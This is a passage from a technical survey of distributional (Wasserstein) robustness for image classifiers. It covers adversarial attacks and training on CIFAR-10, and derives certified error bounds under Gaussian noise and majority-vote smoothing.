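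The experiments date from the early years of adversarial training and used small networks. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with three ways of training against pointwise attacks. All the networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly, and the network trained with their method held up best against small pointwise attacks. Even in this setting, the inner problem had a single peak for only 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty on perturbations to defend against larger ones, this condition failed for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods narrowed. Against large attacks on every pixel, their method did worse than networks trained for such attacks. Their plots of the certificate leave out the statistical error term.

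The idea also helped on a control task in which a program balances a pole on a cart for up to 400 time steps. With a pole twice as heavy, a program trained with perturbed states lasted 334 steps on average, while one trained normally lasted 150. Under five times the gravity, the averages were 399 and 190.

The guarantee also does not cover networks with ReLU units, the most common type. These units compute max(0, z), which has a corner at zero, so the gradient of the loss jumps and no finite L exists. Finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Sinha and colleagues used exponential linear units (ELUs), which round off the corner. On points in a plane with a circular boundary between the classes, their method produced a symmetric boundary with ELUs and a lopsided one with ReLUs. Averaging the loss over Gaussian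 noise also makes it smooth.

### How fast the loss grows with the budget

A fixed price leaves the budget uncertain, because one learns only after training how far the inputs moved. Bai and colleagues (2023) start from the budget instead. Rather than solve the dual problem, they estimate how much a small W_p budget of ε raises the worst expected loss:

worst expected loss ≈ clean loss + ε × Υ, where Υ = ( E ‖∇ℓ‖^q )^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

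∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean input. The growth rate Υ is the mean size of the gradient for W_∞, where q = 1, and the root mean square of that size for W_2. As p approaches 1, Υ approaches the largest gradient size, because a W_1 adversary can put the whole budget where the loss is steepest.

Suppose that half of the inputs have gradients of size 1, the other half have gradients of size 7, and ε = 0.1. A pointwise adversary moves every input by 0.1 and raises the mean loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A W_2 adversary does best by moving each input in proportion to its gradient, so it moves the first half by 0.02 and the second half by 0.14. The root mean square move is still 0.1, but the mean loss rises by (0.02 × 1 + 0.14 × 7)/2 = 0.5. If all the gradients were the same size, the W_2 adversary would have no advantage to first order.

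For small perturbations, the fixed-penalty method divides the budget in the same way. It moves each point by ‖∇ℓ‖/(2γ), while the W_2 perturbation moves it by ε‖∇ℓ‖/Υ. These distances are equal when γ = Υ/(2ε), so the penalty γ that matches a given small budget ε can be calculated from the growth rate Υ.

Bai and colleagues attack a set of test images by repeating this allocation in small steps. At each step they compute the gradient for every image and move the images with the steepest losses furthest. If the total perturbation exceeds the budget, they shrink all the perturbations by the same factor. With a W_∞ budget, the procedure reduces to projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard pointwise attack.

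The attack works best with a loss that ignores images the network already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues built one called ReDLR ("rectified DLR"), which is zero for misclassified images and otherwise equals the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. The DLR loss depends on the gap between the network's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label, divided by the gap between its highest and third-highest scores.

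The growth rate also gives a quick estimate of accuracy under attack. Let W be the mean loss on misclassified clean images, V the mean loss on all clean images, and V′ the mean loss under the worst attack. Then, for small budgets,

accuracy under attack / clean accuracy ≥ (W − V′)/(W − V), approximately.

Each newly misclassified image raises the mean loss by about the gap between a typical wrong answer and a typical right one, so a small rise in loss can account for only a few new mistakes. If W = 2, V = 0.4 and V′ = 0.56, the ratio is at least 1.44/1.6 = 0.9, and a network with 90% clean accuracy keeps at least about 81%. Replacing V′ with V + εΥ avoids the need for repeated attacks. For the largest type of network tested, computing the estimate together with a matching upper estimate took 1.5 seconds per 100 images, against 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack, a standard battery of pointwise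 attacks.

This is not a certificate, because it assumes the budget is small enough that the loss grows linearly and attacks rarely succeed. At a pointwise budget of 8/255 of the pixel range, a common test setting, the supposed lower bound was above the accuracy measured by AutoAttack for some networks. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) adds further terms to the expansion to account for how the loss curves as the budget grows.

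Extending the estimate from a sample to unseen images is harder still. Bai and colleagues rely on the Wasserstein distance between a sample of N images and the population. The guaranteed upper bound on this distance shrinks as N^(−1/n), where n is the number of pixel values in each image. The small photographs in CIFAR-10 have n = 3,072, so going from one image to 50,000 lowers the bound by about 0.4%.

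### Image classifiers under distributional attack

RobustBench is a public collection of networks that withstand pointwise attacks well. Bai and colleagues (2023) attacked its CIFAR-10 networks with pointwise and W_2 budgets of the same size. They measured the change to an image by either the largest change in any pixel value or Euclidean distance. The table gives average accuracy.

| Attack | Largest pixel change, budget 8/255 | Euclidean distance, budget 1/2 |
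|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (AutoAttack) | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| W_2 with cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| W_2 with DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| W_2 with ReDLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

A W_2 adversary is at least as strong as a pointwise one with the same budget, so the figures of 61.3%, 79.0% and 78.7% result from poor searches. With ReDLR, the distributional attack lowered average accuracy by a further 12 points under the pixel measure and 14 under the Euclidean one.

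Networks lost between 6 and 22 percentage points of accuracy under the pixel measure, and their ranking changed. The network with the highest pointwise accuracy fell from 70.7% to 55.2%, while another fell only from 66.1% to 59.3% and ranked first under distributional attack. So a pointwise ranking does not reliably predict how networks compare against an adversary who can spread the budget unevenly.

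Even the ReDLR figures are probably too optimistic, because a gradient attack may miss better perturbations. Bai and colleagues checked this on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They used a slower attack to find a small successful perturbation for each image, then set the W_2 budget to the root mean square of the perturbations' sizes. That budget is therefore enough to make the network misclassify all 1,000 images, but their own attack succeeded on only 934.

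A later attack gets closer to the worst case by directly following the rule of attacking the images with the smallest margins first. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, look for a misclassified point near each image and refine its distance by bisection. They then choose which images to attack to cause the most mistakes within the budget. They may attack only a fraction of an image's probability mass to use up what remains of the budget. With a W_2 budget, this attack reduced accuracy more than the earlier one on every network tested and took less time. It still gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because an image's true margin may be smaller than the distance found.

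### Training against distributional attacks

Bai and colleagues (2025) used the growth rate to build a training method. They started from TRADES, a widely used method for training against pointwise attacks, which minimises

loss on the clean input + β × (largest change in the network's output when an adversary perturbs the input).

The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs, the second rewards predictions that stay the same under attack, and the weight β sets the balance between them. Bai and colleagues keep this objective but let the adversary in the second term spread a W_2 budget over the whole training set. They use ReDLR to find the attack and cross-entropy to train the network. ReDLR can't be used for training because it is flat on misclassified images and so gives no gradient for correcting them.

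Training handles a few hundred images at a time, but how much of the shared budget one image should get depends on the gradients of all the other training images, which change with every update. Recomputing these gradients each time would be far too slow, so the method estimates Υ from a random tenth of the training images before each update. It then gives each batch a budget of ε × (growth rate of the batch)/Υ, so that batches with steep losses get more. Within the batch, a 20-step attack divides this budget among the images.

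Bai and colleagues continued training five pointwise-trained networks for up to 20 passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each cell shows accuracy before and after this extra training. Both kinds of attack had a budget of 8/255.

| Origin of the network | Extra data in its first training | Clean | Pointwise attack | W_2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES | none | 84.9 → 83.7% | 57.1 → 60.0% | 43.0 → 50.5% |
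| Chen and Lee | none | 86.5 → 85.4% | 60.1 → 62.1% | 43.8 → 53.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues | other photographs | 89.5 → 85.9% | 66.4 → 63.4% | 51.0 → 52.1% |
| Cui and colleagues | 20 million synthetic images | 92.2 → 88.9% | 70.9 → 68.7% | 53.2 → 58.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million synthetic images | 92.4 → 91.5% | 70.6 → 69.2% | 52.1 → 55.9% |

All five networks became more accurate under distributional attack but lost some clean accuracy. Pointwise accuracy also rose for the two networks without extra data, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. The tests used the same kind of attack as the training, so a stronger attack could shrink the gains.

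Bai and colleagues attribute the loss of pointwise accuracy to a mismatch between the large extra collection used in the first training of these three networks and the original photographs, which were the only data used in the further training. The same mismatch may also explain the networks' smaller gains against distributional attack. In the network from Cui and colleagues, retraining every layer with the larger step size cut clean accuracy to 64% or less, whereas the original TRADES network stayed at about 83% under the same treatment. This suggests that training on the small dataset can overwrite what a network has learned from a large one. For both networks with synthetic data, retraining only the last layer gave the best results. Using the full synthetic collections for the further training would be impractical because it would require sampling a tenth of 20 million images before every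 update. Training from scratch against both kinds of adversary might avoid the loss of pointwise accuracy, but Bai and colleagues left that for later work.

In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) had earlier shown that TRADES, PGD training and MART are special cases of the dual problem in which any move beyond a fixed radius has infinite transport cost. They replaced the infinite cost with a steep finite one and adjusted the dual multiplier during training, raising it when the average cost exceeded the budget and lowering it otherwise. On CIFAR-10, their version of PGD training raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 42.5% to 44.8%. By the end of training, 78% of pixel changes exceeded the old limit, but none by more than 10%, so this adversary stayed close to a pointwise one. Bui and colleagues also tried Sinha,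 Namkoong and Duchi's method, which keeps the multiplier fixed, but did not get reasonable results.

One can train a second network to generate adversarial perturbations instead of computing a separate perturbation for each input. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) does this with a network whose output is the gradient of a convex function. Yann Brenier proved that, under mild conditions, the map that moves one distribution to another with the smallest mean squared displacement has this form. The restriction therefore excludes attacks that could produce the same perturbed distribution with a smaller mean squared displacement. Tests covered CIFAR-10 and control tasks with uncertain physical parameters.

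All these training methods minimise the worst expected loss, but a lower worst loss does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose that, under the worst attack, one network always gives the correct label a probability of 51%. In a problem with two labels it makes no mistakes, and its mean cross-entropy is 0.673. Another network gives the correct label a probability of 49.9% on 95% of inputs and 99.9% on the rest. It is wrong 95% of the time, yet its mean cross-entropy is lower, at 0.660. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur at any positive budget, for cross-entropy and for many other losses. A loss always ranks classifiers correctly only if it adds a fixed penalty for each mistake to a constant that may depend on the label. Such losses are flat except for a jump at the decision boundary, so gradient training cannot use them. Le and colleagues also found reversals among trained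 CIFAR-10 networks under their attack.

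## The bound on expected adversarial error under Gaussian noise

Without noise, a W_1 adversary can cause mistakes with tiny shifts to inputs just inside the decision boundary. With Gaussian noise, the base classifier receives x + η instead of x, so a tiny shift changes the probability of a mistake only slightly. The total variation distance (TV) between the original and shifted inputs, with noise added to both, limits this change. Kumar and colleagues extended this limit from single inputs to whole populations.

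### The distance between two noisy inputs

Suppose the adversary moves an input from x to x′, a distance of d = ‖x − x′‖. The base classifier then receives a draw from N(x′, σ²I) instead of N(x, σ²I). The TV between these distributions is

TV(N(x, σ²I), N(x′, σ²I)) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1 = erf(d/(2√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The "error function" erf is a rescaled version of Φ and has nothing to do with classification errors.

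To derive the formula, we rotate the axes so that the move lies along the first one. The rotation does not change the noise, which has the same spread in every direction. The move now affects only the first coordinate, which leaves two bell curves on a line, centred at 0 and d. Their probabilities differ most on the set of points where the first curve is higher, which is everything below the midpoint, d/2. This set has probability Φ(d/(2σ)) under the curve centred at 0 and 1 − Φ(d/(2σ)) under the curve centred at d. Subtracting gives the formula. For d = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the two probabilities are 59.87% and 40.13%, so the TV is 19.7%.

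The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 28, more than 100 times the length of a 0.25 move. But only the component of the noise along the move, typically about 0.5, makes the move harder to detect. Dimension can still affect the TV through d. Changing one pixel value by 0.01 gives a TV of 0.8%, while changing all 3,072 by 0.01 moves the image by 0.55 and gives a TV of 42%.

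The formula requires both distributions to have the same covariance. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) prove it for any shared covariance matrix, measuring the perturbation relative to the noise's standard deviation in each direction. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) note in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* that the TV between two Gaussians has no known closed form in general. A defence that adapted the strength of its noise to each input would therefore need a different analysis.

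### The theorem and its proof

Let the W_1 distance between the clean distribution D and the perturbed distribution D̃ be at most ε, with an infinite cost for changing a label. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which also appears in the conference version of their paper, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), states that for the single-draw classifier

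|error under D̃ − error under D| ≤ erf(ε/(2√2σ)).

The proof starts from a coupling of D and D̃ that moves inputs by at most ε on average. The budget guarantees that such a coupling exists, and the infinite label cost ensures that it preserves labels. Each pair (x, x′) drawn from the coupling therefore shares a label y. The change in error is the average change over these pairs in the probability that the base classifier f errs.

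For a single pair of inputs x and x′ at distance d, with a fixed label y, misclassification by f under the noise is an event. By the definition of TV, moving from x to x′ can change the probability of this event by at most ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, by which processing two random inputs cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart. The step uses no information about f. Cohen and colleagues obtain sharper results for individual inputs by also using the probabilities of the labels under the noise. The same step works for any score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between a predicted region of an image and the correct one.

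The change in error for the population is therefore at most E[ψ(d)], an average over moves of different lengths. The function ψ is concave for d ≥ 0, which means that it rises most steeply at 0 and then flattens. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

E[ψ(d)] ≤ ψ(E[d]) ≤ ψ(ε).

The last step holds because ψ is increasing and the average move is at most ε. (An informal summary in the paper calls ψ convex, but the proof needs it to be concave.)

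Jensen's inequality is the only step that uses concavity, and it handles adversaries who distribute the budget unevenly. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the average of ψ(d) is 7.97% if the adversary moves every input by 0.1, 7.93% if it moves half of them by 0.2, and 6.8% if it moves a tenth of them by 1. Concentrating the budget therefore lowers the limit on the damage. Without noise, the damage to an input with margin m is zero until the input has moved by m, and then it is a full error. This step function is not concave, and a W_1 adversary gains by skipping the inputs with large margins.

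Pinot and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 for a pointwise adversary with radius r. The theorem gives the same bound for the W_1 adversary when r = ε, so it extends the guarantee to a larger class of attacks.

Other kinds of noise also work if the TV has an upper bound that is a concave, increasing function of d. For uniform noise on an interval of length b, that function is min(d/b, 1). Noise that takes only the values −1 and 1 gives no protection, because after a shift of 0.001 none of the possible noisy values match the old ones, and the TV jumps to 1.

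### How large is the bound?

For a budget of ε = 0.25, the theorem limits the rise in error to the values below, in percentage points. The last column gives a simpler approximation.

| σ | Largest rise in error | 0.399ε/σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The bound depends only on the ratio of ε to σ, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. For small ε, it grows by about 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.399/σ per unit of ε. Because the bound is concave in ε, it never rises above its tangent at ε = 0, so 0.399ε/σ is also a valid bound, though it exceeds 100% once ε is larger than about 2.5σ.

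The straight-line bound has a shorter proof, which applies the earlier bound of Lε for losses that change by at most L per unit of distance. Misclassification has no such L, but its probability under Gaussian noise does. When an input moves a short distance, noisy values ahead of it become more likely and those behind it become less likely. The worst classifier errs on exactly the values that become more likely, so its error probability rises at the maximum rate, L = 0.399/σ.

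*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives this constant for σ = 1 and any function with values between 0 and 1. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the same constant for the total variation distance between two Gaussians a short distance apart. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a constant twice as large, √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, because its proof uses only the fact that the function lies between −1 and 1.

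Turning the theorem into a certificate requires the clean error of the noisy classifier. Kumar and colleagues estimate it by drawing labelled inputs that the network did not train on, adding noise once to each and counting the mistakes. They then replace the estimate with an upper confidence limit that holds with 99.9% probability. For example, 8,000 mistakes in 100,000 draws give an upper limit of about 8.3% on the clean error, and adding erf(ε/(2√2σ)) gives the certificate. Because the network is fixed before the count begins, the gap between the estimate and the limit does not depend on the number of parameters, unlike the error term in Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's guarantee.

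### The running example with noise

In the running example, where the margins are uniform on [0, 2.5], a W_1 budget of 0.1 raises the error from 0 to 28.3%. We now add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can cause a mistake, and this component is normal with standard deviation 0.5. An input with margin m is therefore misclassified with probability Q(m/0.5), where Q = 1 − Φ. This is 50% on the boundary, 16% at a margin of 0.5 and 2.3% at a margin of 1. The clean error is the average over all margins,

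∫₀^2.5 0.4 Q(m/0.5) dm ≈ 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.399 ≈ 8.0%.

By the theorem, the adversary can add at most 2Φ(0.1) − 1 to the error, which is also about 8.0%. The worst error is therefore at most 15.9%, a little over half the error without noise. The next table repeats the comparison for other budgets.

| W_1 budget | Worst error without noise | Upper bound with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.0% |
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 8.1% |
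| 0.01 | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 28.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 89.4% | 76.2% |

Without noise, the error grows like √ε because the adversary can cause the first mistakes by moving inputs very short distances. An input with a margin of 0.001 is misclassified after a move of 0.001. With noise, f already errs on this input 49.9% of the time, and moving it to the boundary adds only 0.08 percentage points. Moving any input raises its expected error by at most 0.399/0.5 ≈ 0.8 per unit of distance, so the error grows at most linearly in ε.

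This protection raises clean error by 8 points, so it helps only when the adversary's budget is large enough. For budgets below about 0.008, the noisy classifier makes more mistakes with no adversary than the original does under the worst attack.

The choice of σ matters as well. With a budget of 0.1, σ = 0.25 lowers the clean error to 4.0% but lets the adversary add up to 15.9 points, so the bound is 19.8%. With σ = 1, the clean error is 15.9%, the adversary can add 4.0 points, and the bound is 19.9%. More generally, the bound for this classifier is approximately

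0.399 × (0.4σ + ε/σ),

which is smallest at σ = √(2.5ε). For ε = 0.1, that gives σ = 0.5, the value used above. Substituting the best σ gives a bound of about 0.50√ε, compared with an error of 0.89√ε without noise. The growth is therefore linear only if σ stays fixed while the budget changes. A defender who knows the budget and tunes the noise to it gets √ε growth again, but with a bound about 44% below the worst error without noise.

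### The KL bound

Adding noise also makes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence usable, because the noisy distributions overlap. For two Gaussians with covariance σ²I whose means are a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* (2022) extends this to any distributions P and Q. If P_σ and Q_σ are the distributions after adding noise, then

KL(P_σ ‖ Q_σ) ≤ W_2(P, Q)²/(2σ²).

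The proof again uses a coupling of P and Q, which pairs each input x with a partner x′. P_σ is a mixture of Gaussians centred at the points x, and Q_σ is a mixture with the same weights centred at their partners. KL divergence is jointly convex, so the divergence between the mixtures is at most the average divergence between paired components. That average is E[d²]/(2σ²), where d is the distance between x and x′. Choosing the coupling that minimises E[d²] gives the bound W_2²/(2σ²). For labelled data, one applies the argument within each class and averages the results.

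Altschuler and Chewi (2023) call results of this type "reverse transport inequalities" in *Shifted Composition I*. They use the same combination of coupling and convexity to extend bounds from pairs of points to pairs of distributions, for other divergences and for random processes that add noise in many steps.

Pinsker's inequality converts the KL bound into a bound on error. It states that TV ≤ √(KL/2), so an adversary with a W_2 budget of ε can raise the error by at most

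√(ε²/(4σ²)) = ε/(2σ).

*Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* defines TV as twice the usual quantity, which changes the constant in Pinsker's inequality. The KL bound has a slope of 0.5/σ, about 25% steeper than 0.399/σ. At ε = 0.25, it limits the change in error to 50, 25 and 12.5 percentage points for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, compared with 38.3, 19.7 and 9.9 from Kumar and colleagues' theorem. That theorem also covers every W_2 adversary with the same budget, because W_1 ≤ W_2, so the KL bound on error is never the better one.

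In the running example, a W_2 adversary with a budget of 0.1 can cause an error of 16.9% without noise. With σ = 0.5, the TV route gives an upper bound of 15.9%, which proves that the noise helps. The KL route gives 18.0%, which is too loose to show this.

No such KL bound exists for a W_1 budget. Suppose every clean input is at 0 and the adversary moves a share q of them by a distance ε/q, so that the average move is ε for any q. As q shrinks, the KL divergence of the noisy perturbed distribution from the noisy clean one grows without limit, roughly like ε²/(2qσ²), even though the error can change by at most q. KL divergence gives great weight to a few inputs where clean inputs almost never appear, while TV depends only on how many there are.

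Divergences have an advantage when the clean error is very small. For pointwise adversaries, Pinot and colleagues use Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL, to derive a bound that falls to zero along with the clean error.

### Why the noise must come after the attack

Both bounds assume that the adversary perturbs the input before the noise is drawn. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes the same order for the majority-vote classifier. If the adversary can instead perturb the noisy input, the input that reaches the network need not be Gaussian, and the TV step of the proof fails.

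If the adversary acts after the noise is added, even a tiny budget can produce the largest possible total variation distance (TV). Suppose the input is a single number and the adversary rounds its noisy value to the nearest multiple of 0.000001. The average move is only 0.00000025. The noisy value has probability zero of being an exact multiple before the attack and probability one afterwards, so the TV is 1. If the base classifier is right everywhere except at these multiples, the attack raises its error rate from 0 to 100%. Increasing σ does not help, because a wider Gaussian still gives the multiples probability zero.

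That classifier is contrived, but the defence also fails in the running example when the order is reversed. With σ = 0.5, the noise alone causes an error of 8.0%. An adversary who sees the noisy inputs can then push those nearest the boundary across it, flipping another 23.5% of inputs with a W_1 budget of 0.1. The total error is 31.5%, about twice the bound for the correct order and worse than the 28.3% without any noise. Noise spreads the inputs out but still leaves many just inside the boundary, so the adversary's first flips again use almost none of the budget.

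The defender therefore has to add the noise after the attacker's last chance to change the input. Grain from a camera's sensor is added after someone puts a sticker on a stop sign but before someone edits the image file, so it could serve as η only against the sticker. The attacker must also be unable to predict the noise, because someone who knows which random numbers the defender will use can choose x′ to suit them, as if the noise had already been added.

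### No Lipschitz constant for the network

Kumar and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees against Wasserstein shifts assume the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most some constant L per unit of change in the input. The resulting bounds depend on L, which can be enormous for a deep network. A common way to bound L is to multiply the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch distances. If each of 20 layers can double distances, the product is about a million. With a W_1 budget ε of 0.1, the bound Lε is then about 100,000, which is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. The true constant may be far smaller, but it is hard to compute. Even a small L for the network's scores does not directly limit the error rate, because the predicted label still changes abruptly where two scores cross.

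Under Gaussian noise, the probability of a mistake changes by at most 0.399/σ per unit of distance. This constant depends only on the noise, so the bound holds for a linear classifier, a network with 20 layers or any other rule that assigns labels to inputs. It also holds for networks with ReLU units, whose corners rule out the smoothness that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi need. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the corresponding feature of majority-vote certificates a "black-box" property, since they require only the base classifier's answers on noisy inputs.

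However, the theorem limits only the change in error, so a classifier can be perfectly stable and still useless. With ten equally common classes, a network that always returns the same label has an error of 90% before and after any attack. Heavy noise can make an ordinary network behave more like this one by hiding the differences between classes. Pinot and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that picks labels uniformly at random and is therefore completely robust but no more accurate than chance. A certificate is useful only if the network still classifies well when σ is large compared with the budget, so Kumar and colleagues use networks trained on noisy images in their experiments.

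## How tight the Gaussian bound is, and what majority voting changes

The total variation bound allows for the worst possible base classifier, so it often overstates the damage to a particular one. Cohen and colleagues use one more piece of information, the probability p that the base classifier is right about x under the noise. They prove that after a move of length r it is still right with probability at least

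Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Take σ = 0.5 and a move of 0.25. If p = 0.99, the probability of a right answer falls to 96.6% at worst, and if p = 0.9, it falls to 78.3% at worst. The total variation bound allows a drop of 19.7 points in both cases, to 79.3% and 70.3%.

### The worst base classifier is linear

Let A be the set of noisy values that the base classifier labels correctly, and let p be its probability when the noise is centred at x. The worst A is the one that loses the most probability when the centre moves to x′. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this kind of problem for statistical tests in 1933. One builds A from small regions, starting where the new Gaussian's density is lowest relative to the old one's, and stops when A's probability under the old Gaussian reaches p. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh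 and Bojchevski, 2025) compares this to packing a knapsack with the best-value items first and cutting the last one to fit.

For two Gaussians with the same spread, the density ratio depends only on position along the direction of the move, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst A is therefore everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For A to have probability p, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x, which puts it σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of x′ and gives the formula. A linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move attains the bound.

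With two labels, the majority vote stays right as long as the base classifier is right more than half the time. The formula guarantees this for every move shorter than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, R is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. With more labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is also a valid radius, though it may be smaller. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius than the first formula gives, because for any longer move, some base classifier has the same probabilities at x but a different vote at x′.

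### Dividing a mean budget among inputs

Cohen and colleagues' bound concerns one input at a time. No published theorem appears to extend it to a population under a W_1 budget, but the extension follows from their bound and the duality formula used earlier for training. If an adversary moves an input by r, its error probability is at most Φ(r/σ − Φ⁻¹(p)), where p now varies from input to input. For the single-draw classifier,

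worst error within budget ε ≤ min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε + E [ max over r ≥ 0 of ( Φ(r/σ − Φ⁻¹(p)) − γr ) ] }.

Suppose that p = 0.9 for every input and ε = 0.5σ. Without an adversary, the error is 10%. Moving one input by r raises its error to at most Φ(r/σ − 1.28). This curve starts shallow, is steepest at r = 1.28σ and then flattens, so short and very long moves use the budget inefficiently. The adversary gets the most error per unit of distance from moves of 1.88σ, which raise an input's error from 10% to 72.7%. The budget is enough to move 26.5% of the inputs this far, which raises the overall error by 0.265 × 62.7 = 16.6 points.

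No other way of dividing the budget raises the error more, because no move raises it by more than 0.333 per σ of distance, and 0.5 × 0.333 is again 16.6 points. The total variation bound is 19.7 points. Moving every input by 0.5σ, as a pointwise adversary would, raises the error by at most 11.7 points. The total variation bound is the same for both adversaries, so it doesn't show the advantage that the W_1 adversary gets from concentrating the budget.

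A linear classifier attains the 16.6-point bound. If every input lies 1.28σ from a flat boundary, noise carries it across 10% of the time, and the adversary moves 26.5% of the inputs to 0.60σ beyond the boundary. When p varies, the bound still equals the exact worst-case error of a linear classifier with margins σΦ⁻¹(p), where a negative margin means that the input starts on the wrong side.

The running example has a linear classifier, so the formula gives its exact error. With σ = 0.5 and a W_1 budget of 0.1, the worst attack moves the 20% of inputs with margins of up to 0.50 to points 0.24 beyond the boundary, where the base classifier errs 69% of the time. The overall error is 15.5%, barely below the 15.9% bound from total variation. The gap is small because the attacked inputs start close to the boundary, where the noise already makes the base classifier unreliable and even small moves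 noticeably raise its error.

The total variation bound can be exact. If p = Φ(ε/(2σ)) for every input, a linear classifier loses as much accuracy as the bound allows. At ε = 0.5σ, p is 59.9% and the loss is 19.7 points. Kumar and colleagues' theorem therefore cannot be improved without information about how often the base classifier is right. The bound is loosest for classifiers that are nearly always right under the noise, which are the ones a defender would want.

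### Knowing only the average

The sharper bound requires the distribution of p across inputs, which takes many noisy copies of each input to measure. One noisy copy per input gives only the average error. If the defender knows only that this average is 10%, most of the improvement disappears. The base classifier may err 24% of the time on each of 41% of the inputs and almost never on the others. An adversary who moves those 41% by 1.21σ raises the overall error by 18.7 points, and no other distribution of p with the same average allows a larger increase from a shift of that size.

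A pointwise adversary is easier to handle. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality the average accuracy after the attack is at least the value of this function at the average p. If the average is 0.9 and r = 0.5σ, accuracy therefore falls by at most 11.7 points, however the mistakes are spread. Evenly spread mistakes are the worst case for this adversary, whereas the W_1 adversary can do more damage when some inputs are much weaker than others. Pinot and colleagues had earlier remarked that a suitable bound for single inputs can be averaged in this way, and that the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best such bound.

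Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the result to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with, for example, 90% probability. One noisy copy per input was enough to keep this guarantee under attack, with sets about as small as those from an earlier method that needs 70 to 110 copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, by the same three researchers, measures how much is lost by knowing only averages. It replaces the majority-vote certificate with a test that takes little compute but may wrongly pass up to 5% of inputs. With one noisy copy per calibration image, 37.5% of ImageNet images passed at a radius of 0.5, and the test did not work at 0.75. With 20,000 copies per calibration image, 49.8% passed at 0.5 and 38.9% at 0.75.

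### Voting restores the jump at the boundary

A majority vote makes the answer deterministic, but for a linear classifier it also removes the protection that smoothing gives. A Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half of its probability on that side, so for any σ the vote agrees with the base classifier on the input without noise, as Cohen and colleagues show. In the running example, the vote has the same error rates as the unsmoothed classifier, 0% on clean inputs and 28.3% under a W_1 budget of 0.1. A single draw with σ = 0.5 has error rates of 8.0% and 15.5%.

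The certificate is correct here. For an input with margin m, the base classifier is right with probability p = Φ(m/σ), so the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is exactly m. The problem is that the majority vote jumps at the boundary, just as the classifier without noise does.

Voting can help a lot when the base classifier has an irregular boundary. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the base classifier is right everywhere except on stripes of width 0.0001, one every 0.01. No input is more than 0.005 from a stripe, so a W_1 adversary with a budget of about 0.0025 can make this classifier misclassify every input. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 lands on a stripe only 1% of the time, so the vote is right everywhere, with a certified radius of 1.16.

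### A population bound for the majority vote

To flip a vote that is right, the adversary must move the input at least as far as its certified radius R. The earlier rule of attacking the smallest margins first therefore gives a bound, with certified radii in place of margins. Let R = 0 for inputs on which the vote is already wrong, and choose the cut-off t so that

E [ R · 1{R ≤ t} ] = ε.

The error is then at most the share of inputs with R ≤ t. If many inputs have exactly the cut-off radius, the adversary flips only as many of them as the budget allows. An input's true margin is at least its certified radius, so the rule never understates the error. For a W_2 budget, R² and ε² replace R and ε in the cut-off formula.

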